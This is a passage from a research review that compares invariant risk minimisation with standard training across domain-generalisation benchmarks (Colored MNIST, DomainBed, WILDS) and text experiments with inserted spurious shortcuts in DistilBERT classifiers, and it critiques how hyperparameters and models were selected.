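Kamath and colleagues found that the original comparison of IRM with ERM on Colored MNIST favoured IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues picked ERM's settings arbitrarily, but for IRMv1 they tried random settings and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment.

Kamath and colleagues instead trained 100 networks per method, drawing the settings at random from the original ranges, and reported the whole distribution of test losses. They also marked the network with the lowest training objective, which a designer could identify without test data. All results below use squared error.

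On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 still had clearly lower test losses than ERM, so its advantage did not depend on a lucky choice of settings. But the IRMv1 network with the lowest training objective had a notably higher test loss than a model that always outputs 0. Although many of the 100 networks were good, selecting networks by training objective did not find them.

They then changed the noise to match the two-bit problem in which IRMv1's exact solution relies on colour more than ERM's does. IRMv1 lost its advantage, and the two methods had similar test losses. For both, the network with the lowest objective did about as well as always outputting 0. Based on the exact solutions, IRMv1 should have done worse than ERM. It did not, perhaps because the networks did not reach those solutions.

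A further experiment supports this explanation. Kamath and colleagues built a network that processes the greyscale digit and the colour in separate branches, which makes the setup more like the two-bit problem. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer, especially when they made colour the invariant feature and the digit the spurious one. A network can identify the colour almost perfectly, so this version has less of the recognition error that obscures the comparison.

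### DomainBed and WILDS

Domain generalisation means predicting well in an environment absent from training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) argued that inconsistent datasets, networks and model selection rules had made published comparisons of domain generalisation methods unreliable. They built a testbed, DomainBed, and used it to compare nine methods, including ERM and IRM, on seven image datasets. They held out each environment in turn, tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per method, and repeated the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

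They treat the choice of settings as part of the method and compare three rules:

- **Training-environment validation** keeps the model with the best accuracy on unused data from the training environments. This assumes that the test environment is similar.
- **Leave-one-out validation** repeatedly trains without one of the training environments and measures accuracy on it. This assumes that the training and test environments come from the same wider population.
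- **Test-environment validation** uses data from the test environment itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark, and limit it to 20 checks per method with no early stopping.

The two valid selection rules can reject an invariant model. Wald and colleagues found that on Colored MNIST, where colour matches the label in 85% of training examples, validation on the training environments selects a model that follows colour over one that follows the digit. Leave-one-out validation has the same problem when there are only two training environments. Each trial trains on a single environment, so IRM cannot compare environments, and colour still predicts the label well in the held-out one.

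Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that carefully trained ERM matched the state of the art. On four datasets, its average accuracy exceeded the best previously published result by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. Part of that gain came from a larger network, ResNet-50, and from random changes to the training images. Some of these changes altered or removed colour, which built in the assumption that colour should not matter.

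*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reproduces DomainBed results for IRM on the five datasets of natural images and drawings:

| Dataset | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 78.5 ± 0.5 |
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 83.5 ± 0.8 |
| Office-Home (everyday objects) | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 64.3 ± 2.2 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 47.6 ± 0.8 |
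| DomainNet (six visual styles) | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 33.9 ± 2.8 |
| Average | 63.3 | 61.6 |

DomainNet accounts for four fifths of the difference between the averages. GroupDRO, which has no invariance constraint, did about as badly there, at 33.3%, so the cause may be the optimisation rather than the invariance criterion. On the other four datasets the differences are small and differ in sign. Choosing the settings with test-environment data turned IRM's one-point lead on VLCS into a deficit of 0.7 points.

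Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built the *WILDS* benchmark from naturally occurring shifts, including changes in data source and in the mix of subpopulations. According to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, IRM showed no consistent advantage over standard training on this benchmark either.

### What these benchmarks test

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in their datasets other than Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably doesn't affect how an image maps to its label. For example, a drawing and a photograph of a dog are both labelled "dog". If only the distribution of the inputs changes, ERM and ideal IRM converge to the same predictor, so we should not expect IRM to outperform ERM.

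*Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar criticism. Apart from Colored MNIST, DomainBed's datasets contain no deliberate spurious correlation. In the WILDS satellite-image task, label proportions differ between Africa and other regions, but the test images differ mainly because they are several years newer, and the correlation between region and label does not reverse. Waterbirds and CelebA do contain spurious correlations, but their test data do not come from a new environment.

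Even Colored MNIST can be a weak test, depending on the training environments. DomainBed's version has three environments, in which colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. Only holding out the 10% environment tests whether a model can ignore a strong spurious feature. If either of the others is held out, colour agrees with the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled training data, so relying on colour would barely reduce ERM's training error. Averaging over the three tests gives the informative one only a third of the weight.

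*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports the effect of adding a fourth environment. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the new environment, each method's worst accuracy remained far below its median accuracy. The gap was much smaller when colour agreed only 20% of the time. With the 10% environment held out, adding the 20% environment lowers the average agreement in training to 63%. Since the digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, even ERM would then rely on the digit.

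The strength of the spurious correlation also mattered in experiments on clinical data. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, methods designed to generalise to new environments significantly outperformed ERM only when the experimenters added an extreme spurious correlation and reversed it in the test data. ERM then did worse than chance. The other methods did better but remained far below a model trained without the added correlation, so they had recovered only part of the intended signal.

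Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, prove that label noise makes ERM rely more on spurious features when data are finite. Other methods were more robust to noise in their synthetic experiments, but this did not necessarily lead to better results than ERM on real benchmarks. They conjecture that spurious correlations harm ERM less in practice than in constructed examples.

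### Newer reruns and pretrained models

The DomainBed result was still the standard reference in 2026. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a benchmark study of models that combine several types of input, credits it with turning the field's attention to rigorous evaluation. Many newer papers copy the old IRM scores instead of retraining IRM. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) copies them for PACS and VLCS.

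*Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports new runs of ERM and IB-IRM, the version of IRM with an information bottleneck. On PACS, ERM averaged 84.1% accuracy and IB-IRM 82.0%. On VLCS, IB-IRM did better, with 76.4% to ERM's 74.5%. In the DomainBed figures, IRM also trails ERM on PACS and beats it on VLCS. In both sets of runs, most of the invariance method's deficit on PACS came from tests on cartoons and sketches. With ResNet-50, then, which method is more accurate still depends on the dataset.

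Larger pretrained models leave less room to improve on ERM on these datasets. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) took features from CLIP and DINO, two families of large image models, and compared ERM on the pooled data with a method that also uses information about the environment. One configuration of that method averaged 98.6% accuracy on PACS, but with the largest models the method improved on pooled ERM only marginally or not at all. When accuracy is this high, PACS can do little to distinguish IRM from ERM, and the accuracy doesn't show which features the models use. A test that combines pretrained features with a shortcut whose reliability the experimenter controls would be more informative.

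### Three kinds of shortcut in text

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, by Paul Grunenwald and colleagues, reports a test of whether trained models keep the intended features. In earlier work from 2021, Yana Dranker, He He and Yonatan Belinkov found that IRM helped little on MNLI when the environments were the dataset's natural genres, but did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how often a known bias appeared.

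Grunenwald and colleagues used three datasets with balanced classes:

- **Amazon Books:** 100,000 reviews, which the model classifies as helpful or unhelpful.
- **AG News:** 127,600 articles on four topics.
- **IMDB Genres:** 87,533 film descriptions, which the model classifies as thriller or romance.

DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model with fixed weights, turned each text into 768 numbers. ERM and IRMv1 trained only a linear head on these numbers, as in last-layer refitting. The head could not memorise the labels because each environment had at least 35,000 training texts before any subsampling.

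They created shortcuts in three ways:

1. **A feature generated by the label.** They inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words like "the". It matched the label in 70% of texts in one training environment and 90% in the other, and never in the test. They also flipped 20% of the training labels.
2. **A hidden common cause.** A hidden variable influenced the recorded label, and an inserted word revealed this variable with an error rate of 1% or 10%. In the test, the word always indicated the wrong value.
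3. **Selection.** They kept texts so that an existing feature matched the label in 70% or 90% of cases. The feature was the star rating for Amazon and the length of the text for the other two datasets. The test contained only texts where the feature was misleading.

The table shows test accuracy for ERM and then IRM:

| Shortcut | Amazon Books | AG News | IMDB Genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by the label | 11.7%; 67.2% | 41.7%; 79.8% | 14.7%; 72.8% |
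| Hidden common cause | 50.1%; 63.8% | 24.4%; 69.9% | 62.2%; 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%; 72.1% | 75.6%; 83.6% | 20.9%; 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 percentage points. Its accuracy on data like the training data was 2 to 12 points lower than ERM's, as expected of a model that gives up a useful predictor. The tables include no model trained without the shortcuts, equivalent to the greyscale model, so they do not show how much IRM still relied on the shortcuts.

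The experiments met the main conditions for IRM to work. Each shortcut's reliability differed between environments, while the relation between the rest of the text and the label stayed the same. Balanced classes mattered most for IMDB. Grunenwald and colleagues treat the description there as an effect of the label, genre, and such effects generally satisfy sufficiency only when base rates match across environments. They also varied how much the shortcut's reliability differed between environments. With no difference, IRM behaved like ERM. Even small differences helped, and larger ones generally helped more.

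The gain was smallest on IMDB with a hidden common cause because the inserted word was a less useful shortcut for ERM there than on Amazon. The IMDB data were constructed so that a perfect reading of the text would match 87.5% of the recorded labels, while the inserted word matched about 87% and 80% of them in the two environments. On Amazon, a perfect reading would match only 80% of the recorded labels, compared with about 94% and 86% for the word.

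Label noise had a similar effect. With label-generated words on AG News, adding 25% label noise lowered ERM's test accuracy from 80.7% to 30.9% and raised IRM's from 73.3% to 80.5%. Without noise, the article itself predicts the topic well, and the invariance penalty only lowered accuracy.

Grunenwald and colleagues weakened their evidence by choosing λ = 100 for its accuracy under the reversed shortcut, which repeats the selection problem of the original Colored MNIST experiment. Accuracy was also sensitive to λ in one setting, falling from 80% at λ = 100 to 61% at 125, though it usually changed little between 50 and 125.

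The results for the hidden common cause also conflict with each other. In the search over λ, ERM beat every version of IRM on all three datasets and at every noise level. On AG News with 20% label noise, for example, ERM reached 81.4% and IRM with λ = 100 reached 77.0%. Yet Grunenwald and colleagues write that all versions of IRM consistently outperformed ERM. The evidence that IRM removes this kind of shortcut is therefore weaker than for the other two kinds.

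### Gender and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues then tested more meaningful shortcuts using Bias in Bios, a dataset of about 397,000 short biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and resampled the biographies so that people had the more common gender for their profession 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. In the test set, everyone had the less common gender for their profession. Because the biographies contain strong clues about profession, they also flipped 25% of the training labels to make gender a competitive predictor.

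Across ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy rose from 43% with ERM to 79% with IRM. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies, such as physician and nurse, because ERM relied more on gender when the other clues were weak. IRM did not remove the shortcut for every pair. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8% to 47%, still below chance. For DJs and paralegals, the result varied between runs with a standard deviation of 14 points.

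The last experiment used interventions. In 5% of the film reviews used for training, Grunenwald and colleagues replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman or Adam Sandler. Freeman indicated a positive review and Sandler a negative one, always in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. They then tested each review in its original form, with the matching name and with the misleading name. With λ = 100, the accuracies were:

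| Version of the review | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Matching name | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Misleading name | 57.4% | 67.1% |

Over all three versions combined, ERM was more accurate than IRM (73.9% compared with 70.4%). IRM's predictions depended much less on the name, however, so its lower overall accuracy does not by itself show that it failed. IRM was also less accurate on the original reviews, so the penalty had removed some useful information along with the shortcut.

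Separating the two kinds of review gives a less favourable picture of IRM. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the misleading name cost:

| Model | Negative reviews | Positive reviews | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 22.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.6 |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 12.4 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 14.8 | −5.1 | 4.9 |

With λ = 100, adding Freeman to a negative review still reduced accuracy by 15 points, while adding Sandler to a positive review increased it. The average is low partly because these effects cancel. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT's pretraining gave the names unequal associations, so that one penalty weakened them at different rates. IRMv1 imposes only one equation per environment, which does not force both effects to zero.

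The best penalty also depended on how common the shortcut was. With names in 5% or 10% of training reviews, λ = 10 gave the highest overall accuracy. With names in 25%, λ = 25 and λ = 50 did best. At λ = 50, accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 71.7% for ERM, and the average loss of accuracy from a misleading name fell from 29 points to 12. A designer who did not already know the shortcut would have no direct way to measure how common it was, or to choose λ accordingly.
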